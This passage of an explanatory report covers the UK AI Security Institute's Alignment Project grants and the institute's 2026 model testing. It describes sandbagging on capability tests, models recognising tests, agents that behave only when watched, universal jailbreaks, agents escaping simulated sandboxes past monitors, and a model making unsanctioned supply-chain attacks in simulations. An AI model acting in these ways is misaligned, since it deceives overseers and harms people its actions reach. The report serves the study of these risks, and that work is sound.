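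However, the institute said it assessed the first-stage forms "holistically" when asked which criteria counted most. Both statements can be true if reviewers set a low pass mark for each criterion and used their overall judgement to choose among the forms that passed. The institute doesn't seem to have published any pass marks.

It also warned people changing careers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered work "in the field". This probably meant the applicant's own field, since requiring past work in alignment would contradict the invitation to experts who had never considered the subject. On that reading, an economist's work in economics would count.

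### The sponsors' part in the decision

The institute's research sponsors, the experts who help applicants improve their proposals, also did the first round of quality reviews. They reduced the field to 101, and each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about four weeks. The sponsor could narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks and check the final draft. According to UK AISI, applicants also worked on their "theory of change", their account of how the research would eventually make AI safer.

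A panel then assessed the full applications and made recommendations to a selection board, which took the decisions. The institute said it excluded sponsors from the panel "to avoid advocacy bias". Sponsors were also not allowed to tell applicants the result.

A sponsor who had spent a month on a proposal couldn't vote for it, which answers the most obvious objection to the Challenge Fund's procedure. All 101 finalists had the same kind of help, so nobody gained an advantage just from having a sponsor. But some sponsors were presumably better or more diligent than others, and the panel would have struggled to tell how much of a good proposal was the sponsor's work.

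But the exclusion came after most of the decisions. Of roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, about 700 failed at the stage where the sponsors were the reviewers. If the sponsors preferred ideas close to their own research, the panel couldn't correct for it, because it never saw the proposals they rejected. This is a reasonable worry, since the institute had already acknowledged that its list of problems reflected what its staff and collaborators worked on. The institute matched sponsors to proposals by subject, and the sponsor who helped an applicant may well have been the one who had shortlisted them.

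It is also unclear how independent the panel was. AISI described it as independent of the sponsors, but that doesn't mean it was independent of AISI. The announcement of the awards mentions "expert reviewers and a moderation board" without naming anyone, whereas AISI did name the chair of the panel for the systemic grants. A panel of the sponsors' close colleagues would be a much weaker check than one of outside academics.

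The sponsors stay involved after the award, typically through monthly calls. A sponsor who helped design a project may be slow to conclude that it isn't working. The Alignment Project team reviews the final report, which reduces this risk a little.

One award also raises a concern about conflicts of interest. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant, and Bengio is one of the project's expert advisers. The UK government described the project as "led by" its advisory board. Nothing suggests that Bengio had a part in choosing LawZero, and a rule against funding anyone connected with an adviser would exclude some of the best people in a small field. The institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest throughout, but it doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it handled this one.

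### The odds of winning

The table compares the three programmes. The institute gave only minimum figures for applications, so the percentages based on them are upper limits.

| | Systemic grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 by about June 2025 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not published | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | Not published | 60 |
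| Applications that reached the shortlist | At most 27% | Unknown | At most 13% |
| Shortlisted proposals that won | 24% | Unknown | 59% |
| Applications that won | At most 6.7% | Unknown | At most 7.5% |

Applicants had about the same chance of winning a systemic grant as an Alignment Project grant, but the Alignment Project rejected a larger share of them at the first stage. It turned down about seven in eight applications at that point and then funded most of the rest, while the systemic programme rejected about three quarters of the remaining applications at each stage.

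Rejecting applicants on a short form saves them work. Only 41 Alignment Project teams wrote a full application without winning a grant, compared with more than 280 applicants to the systemic programme, which asked for the proposal itself at the start. The drawback is that the most selective stage relied on the least information. In the Metascience Unit's trial, even three reviewers per application agreed only moderately well, and the institute hasn't said how many people read each 1,200-word form. Different readers might have produced a noticeably different shortlist.

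The 59% probably also owes something to money that arrived late. If the average grant was £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. By February the fund had grown to £27 million, enough for 60. OpenAI described its grant as paying for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. Some of the 60 may therefore have been good enough in November but too far down the list to afford. (This is rough arithmetic, because the institute hasn't published the size of each grant.)

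The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the grantees came from eight countries. Without a breakdown of applications by country, it is impossible to say whether applicants elsewhere did worse or whether most applications came from those eight.

Unsuccessful applicants could revise a proposal for a future round, but the institute would reject exact copies. It gave them no individual feedback, whereas EPSRC sends rejected applicants the reviewers' comments. Writing 700 explanations would have been a lot of work, but even a single line would have helped a newcomer, who otherwise can't tell whether the idea was irrelevant, badly explained or already tried by alignment researchers.

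### A week to read 800 forms

The institute planned to announce its shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If, for illustration, two people each spent 20 minutes on every form, the reading would take 533 hours, or a full working week for about 14 people. Some forms had presumably arrived earlier, so the schedule was tight but possible. For the systemic grants, more than 150 reviewers had about three weeks to assess 300 proposals.

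Full applications were due on 15 October, and the institute expected to tell applicants its decision between 5 and 19 November. Successful applicants had two weeks to sign the funding agreement once the institute issued it, and projects would ideally start within another two weeks.

The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date. The decisions may still have been made on time, since the institute could have told the winners privately in November and waited for signed agreements, the new partners or the summit in India where ministers announced the awards. At least one winner published its news earlier. ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research centre, released *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) on 10 February.

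Part of the list may also have stayed open after November. OpenAI's claim that its money increased the number of funded projects makes most sense if the institute still had some approved proposals waiting for funding. Those applicants may have heard much later than the others. Accounts from rejected applicants could help settle this, but none seem to be public.

### Four months or two years?

In the first version of its answers to applicants, published on launch day, AISI recommended that all projects last four to six months and said it would consider longer ones case by case. At the webinar on 11 August, several people asked how they could hire staff for such short projects.

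Their objection was a good one. If a university hears the outcome on 19 November and needs four months to recruit a researcher (again an invented figure), that person starts in late March. A six-month project that began in early December would have little more than two months left, while a two-year project would still have about 20. Very short grants therefore suit teams that already employ the right people, but they are a poor way to bring new researchers into a field, which was one of the programme's main purposes.

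Two days after the webinar, the institute published a second version. It kept the recommendation of four to six months for projects the institute funded directly, but gave six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The institute also told applicants that they could include recruitment time in their plans and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal for that alone. Projects could start as late as March 2026 if necessary. Grants could pay for postdoctoral researchers and PhD students, although not for a whole four-year PhD.

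Some confusion remained about how long projects could last. One person at the webinar thought the range was four to 18 months, and the separate guidance on costs was still based on four to six. For that reason, the guidance excluded equipment for long-term use and any spending on training, since teams were expected to have the necessary skills already.

The institute doesn't appear to have explained why it wanted its own projects to be so short. The reason may be the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March, four months after a project could have started under the original timetable. Departments often find it easier to spend money within one year than to promise it for the next.

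The recommendation was flexible in practice. ELLIS Institute Tübingen reported that DSIT was funding its project for two years and would pay for five full-time researchers. Either the AI Security Institute relaxed its own advice or DSIT was passing on money from other partners. The grant was probably one of the larger ones, because even the usual maximum of £1 million would come to only £100,000 per researcher per year.

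The Canadian awards fall in between, lasting one year with a possible second. This makes hiring easier than a six-month award does, but a professor who wants to hire someone for two years can still promise only one.

### What the money covers

Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute was willing to consider larger requests, and it assured applicants that asking for more wouldn't hurt their chances if they could justify the amount. However, it later said that the largest grant it had awarded was £1 million.

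The project pays grantees monthly in arrears, with an advance only in exceptional cases, which are the terms the Challenge Fund eventually adopted. The delay matters more than it does for the Challenge Fund because the grants are larger. An organisation spending £1 million evenly over two years has to cover about £42,000 a month until it is reimbursed.

For overheads such as rent and administration, applicants could claim a flat 20% of their labour costs, so a team with £300,000 in salaries would get another £60,000. They could instead calculate their real overheads, but the institute would then have to check the figures, which would take longer. The flat rate could save a small charity some accounting, while a university with expensive laboratories and a large administration would probably prefer to calculate its real overheads.

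Applicants abroad had to convert their budgets into pounds at the rate on the day they applied, and they receive the grant in pounds. Suppose an American university needs $520,000 and the pound is worth $1.30. It asks for £400,000. If the pound later falls to $1.20, the same grant is worth $480,000 and the university is $40,000 short. It can't allow for this in advance, because the rules exclude contingency costs. It could ask for more money, but the institute didn't guarantee any. (If the pound rises, of course, the university gains.)

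The agreement is between the funders and the host organisation, not the researcher. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. This is a risk for people on short contracts who might be offered a better job during a two-year project. A host that can't finish the work may have to return some of the money unless it has a valid reason.

Applicants may not have been able to read this agreement before they applied. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post encouraging people to apply, pointed out that the project's website described the agreement as standard and non-negotiable but had placeholder text instead of a link to it. The first version of the institute's answers described the terms as "not negotiable", and the second softened this to "typically not negotiable".

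### Owning and publishing the results

Grantees own what they create, but they give the Alignment Project a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it. The licence isn't exclusive, so a grantee can also sell software it creates to others. The project can pass its rights on to others. If a university team invents a better way to monitor AI agents, for instance, the institute could use it in its own tests or let a developer use it.

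This is sensible for a programme meant to make AI safer, because a method that a grantee kept secret or priced out of reach would protect very few people. The published terms don't specify whether the licence to use the results belongs to every member of the Alignment Project, a coalition that includes several AI companies, or only to the institute. The difference would matter a great deal to a grantee hoping to sell a product to one of those companies.

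The systemic grants required grantees to release software under an open-source licence and make reasonable efforts to share their findings. The Alignment Project's published terms don't seem to include either rule. AISI said it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. It expected the standard reporting rules for grants to apply in most cases, with extra conditions for commercial or sensitive information where investors were involved.

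Some flexibility is reasonable, because a paper on how a model could evade its monitors might help someone build such a model. But young academics need publications to get their next job, and they would want to know the rules before joining a project. At least one large grant seems to allow openness, since the Tübingen team plans to release its results as open source, including the code and the recipes for training models to misbehave.

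### Companies, subsidies and shares

The Alignment Project was open to companies, which the Challenge Fund hadn't invited to apply. To avoid giving some firms an unfair advantage, British law restricts how much public money can go to an "enterprise", meaning an organisation that sells goods or services in a market. An enterprise could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in grants of this kind over three financial years.

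Whether the limit applies depends on what an organisation does rather than what it calls itself. A university doing basic research normally isn't an enterprise, but AISI said a research body that sells AI models commercially might count as one. New grants normally count towards the same limit as old ones, so a start-up that had already received £200,000 could get only another £115,000, compared with the £1 million available to a university.

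Venture capital was the other route, and AISI promised details later. The forum post put the amounts at $100,000 for a company just starting out and up to $1 million or $2 million for others. These figures may be approximate, because the post also listed Google DeepMind as a collaborator, and the company isn't on any official list of backers.

Grants to companies were limited to £315,000 and investors want a return, so research that gave a company nothing to sell probably had a better chance of being funded at a university or a non-profit.

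## The sixty funded projects and their first results, 2026

The Alignment Project's first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, but the UK government didn't name the countries. UK AISI published a list of the winners with its February announcement and described three projects at length. The announcement doesn't include a breakdown of the 60 by field or the number of grantees who were new to alignment.

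The table lists nine projects that the institute, its partners or the grantees have described in some detail. Brooks covers the four awards to Canadian universities, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced its own award. For the last project, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) credits the Alignment Project with part of its funding. The right-hand column gives the institute's research area closest to each project, and some of these matches are debatable.

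| Project | Organisations | Closest research area |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design | LawZero | Interpretability |
| Rules and incentives for AI agents | Yale, MIT | Economic and game theory |
| More predictable training | Stanford | Learning theory |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Toronto | Economic and game theory |
| Corrective training after release | Alberta | Post-training |
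| Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Toronto | Learning theory |
| Estimating the chance of rare failures | Alberta | Probabilistic methods |
| Models that recognise tests | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Benchmark design |
| Whether early training on principles survives later training | Arcadia Impact | Post-training |

None of the nine is mainly about complexity theory, cryptography or cognitive science. The absence of complexity theory stands out because debate, the institute's favourite method, comes largely from that field. But the sample is small and lopsided, with five of the nine in Canada, mostly because CIFAR described all its awards. The institute says that the full set includes cognitive science, and the other 51 projects may well include theorists who work on debate.

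The sample suggests that the institute reached beyond the existing alignment community. Economists lead one of the projects and physicists lead two, while LawZero, Arcadia Impact and the Tübingen team already worked on AI safety. Researchers from other fields may not be new to alignment, though. Andrew Koh, an economist at Columbia University who works with the Yale and MIT team, is also affiliated with Google DeepMind.

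### Keeping track of who said what

LawZero's Scientist AI responds to a weakness in how language models learn from web text. They train by predicting what comes next, so a sales pitch and a measurement in a scientific journal are both text to imitate. LawZero is adding a system it calls contextualization, which tracks where each piece of web data came from and how trustworthy the source is. For example, when a company selling a herb writes that it cures migraine, a model could learn that the company made the claim, which is true even if the herb is useless, rather than learning the claim as fact.

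Tracking sources also prevents double counting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds against the migraine claim start at ten to one, and that a website is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent websites would double the odds in the claim's favour ten times, making it about 99% likely. If all ten copied the same press release, they should count as one source, and the claim is only 17% likely.

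UK AISI says this should also make the model less likely to pick up undesirable behaviour from human discourse. That seems plausible, since a model that attributes a manipulative email to a particular person should be less likely to write that way itself.

The other half of the design has two components, a proposer that generates hypotheses and a checker that tests them. If infections rise in a hospital, the proposer might suggest the water as the cause, and the checker would see whether the affected wards share a water supply. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker that pursued its own goals could give biased verdicts.

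The design could fail in several ways. Two components that train together might come to use ordinary phrases with private meanings, so people reading the messages wouldn't learn the real reasoning. The proposer could also learn to offer hypotheses that the checker is bad at refuting. Somebody also has to decide which sources are trustworthy, and one bad decision could affect thousands of documents. UK AISI calls the work "essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems", which is a strong claim for a design that doesn't seem to have produced any published results under the grant yet.

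### Setting limits for an agent with unknown aims

Economists use mechanism design to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. An auctioneer, for example, doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder. One solution is to sell it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Bidders then have no reason to understate what they would pay, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. In information design, a related field, the designer chooses what people know before they act, as when a tax office keeps secret which returns it will audit.

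In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply these ideas to AI agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. They hope to influence an AI system through incentives without explaining what goes on inside it, just as, they point out, an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the brain makes choices. Their approach requires only that a system's choices be consistent, because economists can then describe it as if it had preferences, whether or not it literally wants anything.

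In their simplest examples, the right action is a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows θ and chooses an action a. The person's loss is (a − θ)², but the agent acts as if the loss were (a − θ − b)², so it always tries to overshoot θ by its bias, b. The person doesn't know θ and can only set an upper limit on a.

A shop's AI agent might order stock when the right amount is anywhere between nothing and £1,000. If the agent always tries to spend £250 too much, b is 0.25 and the best spending cap is 1 − b, or £750. When the right order is £300, the agent still spends £550. When it is £600, the cap limits the agent to £750 rather than £850. When it is £900, the cap makes the agent spend too little. Overall, the cap cuts the average loss by a third, from 0.0625 to about 0.042.

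The owner's problem is harder if models have different biases and a capability test decides which cap each one gets. A strong model can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model can't pass a test that is too hard for it. Suppose weak models overshoot by £400 and strong ones by £100, so the owner wants a cap of £600 for weak models and £900 for strong ones. This works well because a strong model that failed the test on purpose would only get a tighter cap.

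If the strong models are instead the more misaligned ones, the owner would like to give them the £600 cap, but they can deliberately fail the test and get the £900 cap intended for weak models. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is useless in this case in their model, and that the owner can do no better than setting the same cap for both types. If the two types are equally likely and both can spend that much, the best cap, in thousands of pounds, is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², which gives about £708.

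This result is uncomfortable because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that make a model's release depend on its tested abilities, and a common worry is that more capable models will be harder to align. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the developer knows how bias changes with ability and that strong models can hide their ability without any risk of exposure. Bergemann and colleagues mention that adding a little noise to a model may help to reveal hidden abilities, which would weaken the second assumption. They also say that their setting is oversimplified and that they hope it will lead to more serious empirical work.

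The framework also assigns a value to interpretability, defined as how certain the developer is about an agent's bias. Without a cap, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance. A training method that always produces a bias of 0.3 therefore has an expected loss of 0.09. One that produces either 0 or 0.4, with equal chances, has an expected loss of 0.08, so it is slightly better despite being less predictable. Once the developer can also choose the best permissions, certainty and alignment become complements, so understanding a model well is worth more if the model is fairly well aligned on average.

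The result closest to the institute's own agenda concerns a weak AI monitor, which may itself be biased, supervising a stronger system for a person. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. Whatever the monitor's bias, its best choice is the schedule that makes the stronger system act exactly as the person wants. However, the monitor has to observe the stronger system's bias, for example by reading its reasoning. A real monitor might not be able to do so, particularly if the stronger system has learned to hide its bias.

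The grant probably paid for much of this work. The paper is a preliminary version from September 2026, about seven months after the awards, and Bergemann and colleagues credit only the Alignment Project for financial support. They also thank Jacob Pfau, who had helped sketch the safety case for debate, so they have evidently been talking to people who work on the institute's questions.

### What forgetting adds

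The economists also plan to study memory design. Developers can decide what an AI system remembers, and UK AISI says this may allow them to shape behaviour in ways that aren't possible with people.

For example, a developer might test an agent nine times and then use it once for real, on tasks that look identical. The agent knows this schedule. Misbehaving in real use gains it 5 points, and misbehaving in a test loses it 1 point because the developer notices and corrects it. An agent that remembers the earlier runs can behave well nine times and misbehave on the tenth. For an agent that forgets every run, any given task has a one-in-ten chance of being real. On average, misbehaving gains it 0.5 points and loses it 0.9, so it does better to behave every time.

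Unlike staff who remember last week's inspection, an AI system can be made to forget a test. But this only works if nothing else gives the test away, and forgetting also makes an assistant less useful because it can't learn what its user likes. The project is also meant to study this trade-off by modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. None of the five applications in the September paper deals with memory, the most unusual part of the proposal, so that work is still to come.

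### Training without friction

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to influence an AI system earlier, during training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In ordinary gradient descent with momentum, the model is like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape whose height is the loss. The ball gradually loses speed to friction until it stops in a valley. This usually finds a good valley, but it is hard to predict which one.

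Removing the friction isn't enough, because an ordinary ball would speed through the bottom of the valley and up the other side. In *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022), G. Bruno De Luca and Silverstein proposed a different kind of motion, Energy Conserving Descent. They showed that it spends much more of its time at low loss than ordinary frictionless motion.

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) compares a basic version to a rolling snowball that gets heavier as the loss falls. The ball's mass is (F − F₀)^(−η), where F is the current loss, F₀ is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, and η determines how quickly the mass grows. The total energy stays the same, so the ball slows down as it gets heavier. If η is 2, halving the gap between F and F₀ halves the ball's speed.

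If the motion is chaotic enough and goes on for long enough, the chance of finding the ball at a particular setting Θ of the parameters follows a known formula:

p(Θ) ∝ (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

Here d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and η equal to 2, a setting with half the gap is 1,024 times as likely. With millions of parameters, the preference for low loss is much stronger. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein used this sort of reasoning in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023) to predict that raising η above 1 would improve optimisation. They also cautioned that lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers to new questions.

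The work might help alignment in cases where two outcomes have the same loss. For example, one kind of model might really be helpful, while another only appears helpful to whoever grades it. The formula implies that training is then more likely to produce whichever kind corresponds to more settings of the parameters. If the deceptive kind has 99 times as many settings, training would produce it 99% of the time. Simple solutions often have more such settings than complicated ones, which is presumably why the Stanford team wants to learn how to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", as UK AISI puts it.

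A developer who knew the distribution could in principle calculate these odds and change the training to improve them. But nobody can count the settings that make a large model deceptive, and it is often hard to tell which models are deceptive. So the formula makes the question more precise, but doesn't by itself make training predictable in the sense that matters for safety.

A more basic problem was that the method trained language models badly. Silverstein and colleagues traced this to attention, the part of the model that decides which earlier words matter. Attention compares two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Rotating both sets together doesn't change the result, just as turning a sheet of paper doesn't change the angle between two arrows drawn on it. Without friction, the ball can keep spinning in these useless directions, which uses up energy it needs to go downhill. The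 remedy is to add random numbers to the queries, and to another set called values, so that the rotations do change the result.

They tested this on a small model, with 124 million parameters, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The best loss with Energy Conserving Descent fell from 3.93 to 3.35, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 51 equally likely tokens and choosing among 29. Two more complicated methods, AdamW and SOAP, reached 3.38 and 3.33 at their best. Energy Conserving Descent needs less memory than either.

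The improvement depended heavily on an unusual component in the model. With a more common one, the loss was 3.17 before the change, which reduced it by only 0.03. Scores on a set of logic puzzles rose by about five percentage points on average, but they varied so much between runs that this could easily be due to chance. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the experiments didn't test whether the method makes alignment easier.

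This work began before the grant. The paper appeared in early February 2026, before the awards became public, and it credits other funders. Ganguli isn't among its authors. The Alignment Project is paying for the next steps, which are to test the method at a meaningful scale and find out whether predictable training gives developers any practical control.

### How 164 examples undid 190 million tokens

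The clearest experimental result so far, on alignment midtraining, is discouraging. Companies usually train a language model on a huge amount of ordinary text and then on examples of how an assistant should behave, but the examples can't cover every situation. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on many documents describing the principles it should follow. Developers hope it will then apply those principles in situations the examples don't cover.

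Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. A charter requires the clerk to give priority to the qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. A clerk motivated by saving money would pick the cheapest crew instead. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 example decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

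When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second copy, trained on documents about saving money, picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Up to this point, midtraining had worked as intended.

The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model that had followed the charter 90% of the time now did so only 13% of the time. When the team instead made 2% of the other model's examples favour the charter, that model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

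This is a little less surprising than it sounds. The other 98% of the examples didn't indicate which motive was right, so the 164 were the only evidence on that question at the final stage. Still, real training data is bound to contain some bad examples, and a method that fails whenever a few of them favor the wrong motive isn't reliable protection.

A developer who questioned the versions of the model from before and after the 164 examples would have had little reason to suspect that one of them usually broke the rules. Both showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

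Midtraining also did poorly at teaching clauses that the final examples didn't illustrate. In another experiment, the final examples all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, midtraining raised the larger model's success rate from 19% to 53% and that of a smaller model, Gemma 27B, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the team removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This is a problem because developers want midtraining mainly for behaviour they can't demonstrate.

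With a different model, the advantage from midtraining was 34 percentage points when the final training used imitation of examples, but only 8 when it used trial and error. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and relied mainly on this one invented task. They also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. According to their review of other evidence, researchers at Anthropic found that some benefits of midtraining survive later training, while researchers at OpenAI found that the benefits tend to disappear.

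The paper credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and doesn't specify what each paid for. Anthropic backs the Alignment Project and has published research in favour of midtraining, yet the project helped pay for this paper, which found serious weaknesses in the technique. That is one piece of evidence against the worry that company money would lead grantees to soften their criticism.

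### Failures that ordinary tests miss

A related problem is that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, who lead the Tübingen project, plan to measure how well models can recognise tests and to find ways to counteract this ability.

The team promises several kinds of tools. Probes check a model's internal activity for signs that it takes the current conversation for a test. Steering changes that activity, so researchers could suppress the signs and see whether the model behaves differently. Both need models known to have the problem, so the team will also publish recipes for creating them. Without such models, if a probe found nothing, researchers couldn't tell whether the model hadn't noticed the test or the probe didn't work. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen also mentions the safety of AI systems that do AI research,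 because it expects they will probably play a large part in aligning future systems. A system that works honestly only during tests would be unsuitable for that work.

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is working on the institute's question about very rare failures. If a model has no failures in n conversations, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million conversations without a failure.

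According to Brooks, Jiang wants to use standard statistical methods for studying rare events, which people who evaluate language models have mostly neglected. One well-known method breaks the event into stages. Perhaps one conversation in 100 turns to a risky subject, one in 100 of those leads the model to consider helping, and one in 100 of those ends in real harm. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million. A tester who can start new runs from each stage may need only a few thousand runs in total, because about ten in every 1,000 will reach the next stage. With a language model, it is hard to choose stages that lie on the way to the failure. A model that suddenly does something harmful in a harmless-looking conversation would skip them.

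Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, asks whether developers can fix misbehaviour after release by training a model on a small number of corrections. The project is meant to establish whether this is a trustworthy safety mechanism or whether something more fundamental is needed. The midtraining results show that a small number of examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so corrections may need little data, but the next small batch of data could undo them just as easily.

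Zhijing Jin at Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together. This complements the economists' project. Even an agent that is safe on its own might behave differently when other agents can reward it or cover for it.

### Is all of this alignment research?

Some of these projects could have won ordinary grants in physics, economics or machine learning, so it is fair to ask why an alignment fund should pay for them.

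Yonatan Kahn's project at Toronto is the easiest to criticise. Kahn, a physicist, plans to simulate particle-physics data and use it to study how AI systems learn, generalise and improve with size. The results would interest almost anyone who trains neural networks, including people who only want more powerful ones. The Stanford project is open to a similar criticism. In their February paper, Silverstein and colleagues wrote that it is useful to improve language models "in order to further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". That goal is an odd fit for a safety fund, though the fund doesn't appear to have paid for the paper.

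The UK AI Security Institute's general reply is that progress on alignment "won't come from one discipline alone", and it expects contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. That is a good argument for inviting physicists and economists to apply, but it doesn't justify any particular project they propose.

There are better arguments for the individual projects. In Kahn's case, researchers can't easily tell whether a model trained on web text has learned what lies behind the text or a shortcut that happens to work. They can tell with simulated data, because they chose the underlying parameters themselves. The trading-clerk experiment raised the same uncertainty, since two very different motives produced identical decisions until the situation changed. The connection is real, but getting from particle physics to a safer model takes several steps, and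 any of them could fail.

Bergemann and his fellow economists offer their framework to explain existing safety practices and provide a common language for alignment failures. They also have a definite result about when capability tests can fail to restrain a misaligned model. The result comes from a very simple theoretical model, but a company could still use it to reconsider how much its release policy should depend on test scores.

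The Stanford grant will have been an excellent use of the money if the steering experiments show that a developer can use Energy Conserving Descent to make an aligned model more likely. If the method is only a cheaper way to train the same models, the critics will have been right about the project.

Outsiders could judge these links more easily if they could read the theory of change that each shortlisted team wrote with the institute's help, but these documents don't seem to be public. A paragraph from each would let an alignment researcher check the physicist's reasoning, and might show other physicists what kind of project the institute is looking for.

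## After the first round: grants beside the institute's own testing, 2026

When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first 60 projects in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and in March it still expected to reopen them then. By mid-August it was saying on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

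The notice gives no reason for the change, and the institute doesn't seem to have explained it elsewhere or announced a new programme by early December. The wording doesn't rule out a second round in 2027. According to the same page, the coalition may consider projects worth more than £1 million in the future, although that line may be older than the notice.

The change matters most to the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants, whom the institute had invited to revise their proposals for a future round. It may also matter to companies, which could apply to the Alignment Project but could not apply to a strictly academic programme. As with the systemic grants, a planned stage did not open on time, though this time the institute told people.

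The institute's testing of AI models continued in the meantime, and its results made the research that the grants pay for look more urgent.

### What the institute was testing

The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, its then director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). That was about twice the 16 that Ilott and Leung had reported in November 2024. The tests covered chemistry and biology, cyber-attacks, software engineering, persuasion and early signs that a model could copy itself. Staff also attacked models' safeguards. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, they found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals on a wide range of requests.

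In 2026 the institute also tested whether AI agents would do things nobody had asked them to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute's staff gave the model cybersecurity exercises and watched whether it attacked targets outside them. They looked especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something the target relies on, such as a software package, instead of attacking the target directly. Other language models simulated the whole exercise, so the attacks couldn't hurt anyone. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

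The test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The staff had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, because they wanted to know what the model would attempt without them.

The institute had good reason to use a simulation. In August it had reported an incident in its own cyber testing. It had given agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

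### Why models are getting harder to oversee

Developers can't guarantee that an agent will behave, so they often use a second AI model as a monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm.

The written reasoning helps because many actions are ambiguous. If an agent copies a customer database to another server, it might be making a backup or stealing the data. If the agent has written down its reasons, they may show that it is stealing.

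In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how this kind of oversight could break down, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. The report explains that oversight also includes auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute then began to use its tests of new models to measure the properties that oversight depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

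The institute's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When staff told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

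An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year and attempt something harmful in one task in 10,000, which makes 100 attempts. If a monitor catches 95% of them, five succeed. If the monitor comes to catch only 80%, 20 succeed. To get back to five, the company would have to make the agents a quarter as likely to attempt harm.

The Alignment Project's two goals correspond to the two parts of this calculation. Control research is meant to stop more of the attempts, and alignment research to reduce their number. If monitors get worse, alignment has to improve to keep the risk the same.

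### Findings that match the grants

Several of the AI Security Institute's findings raise problems that it had already asked outside researchers to work on. One concerns models with published weights, which anyone can copy and retrain. The institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

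The table pairs these findings with the closest research that the institute requested or funded. The matches are approximate.

| Finding from testing | Closest grant research |
|---|---|
| Models solve hard problems without visible reasoning | Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity (a question set by the Alignment Project) |
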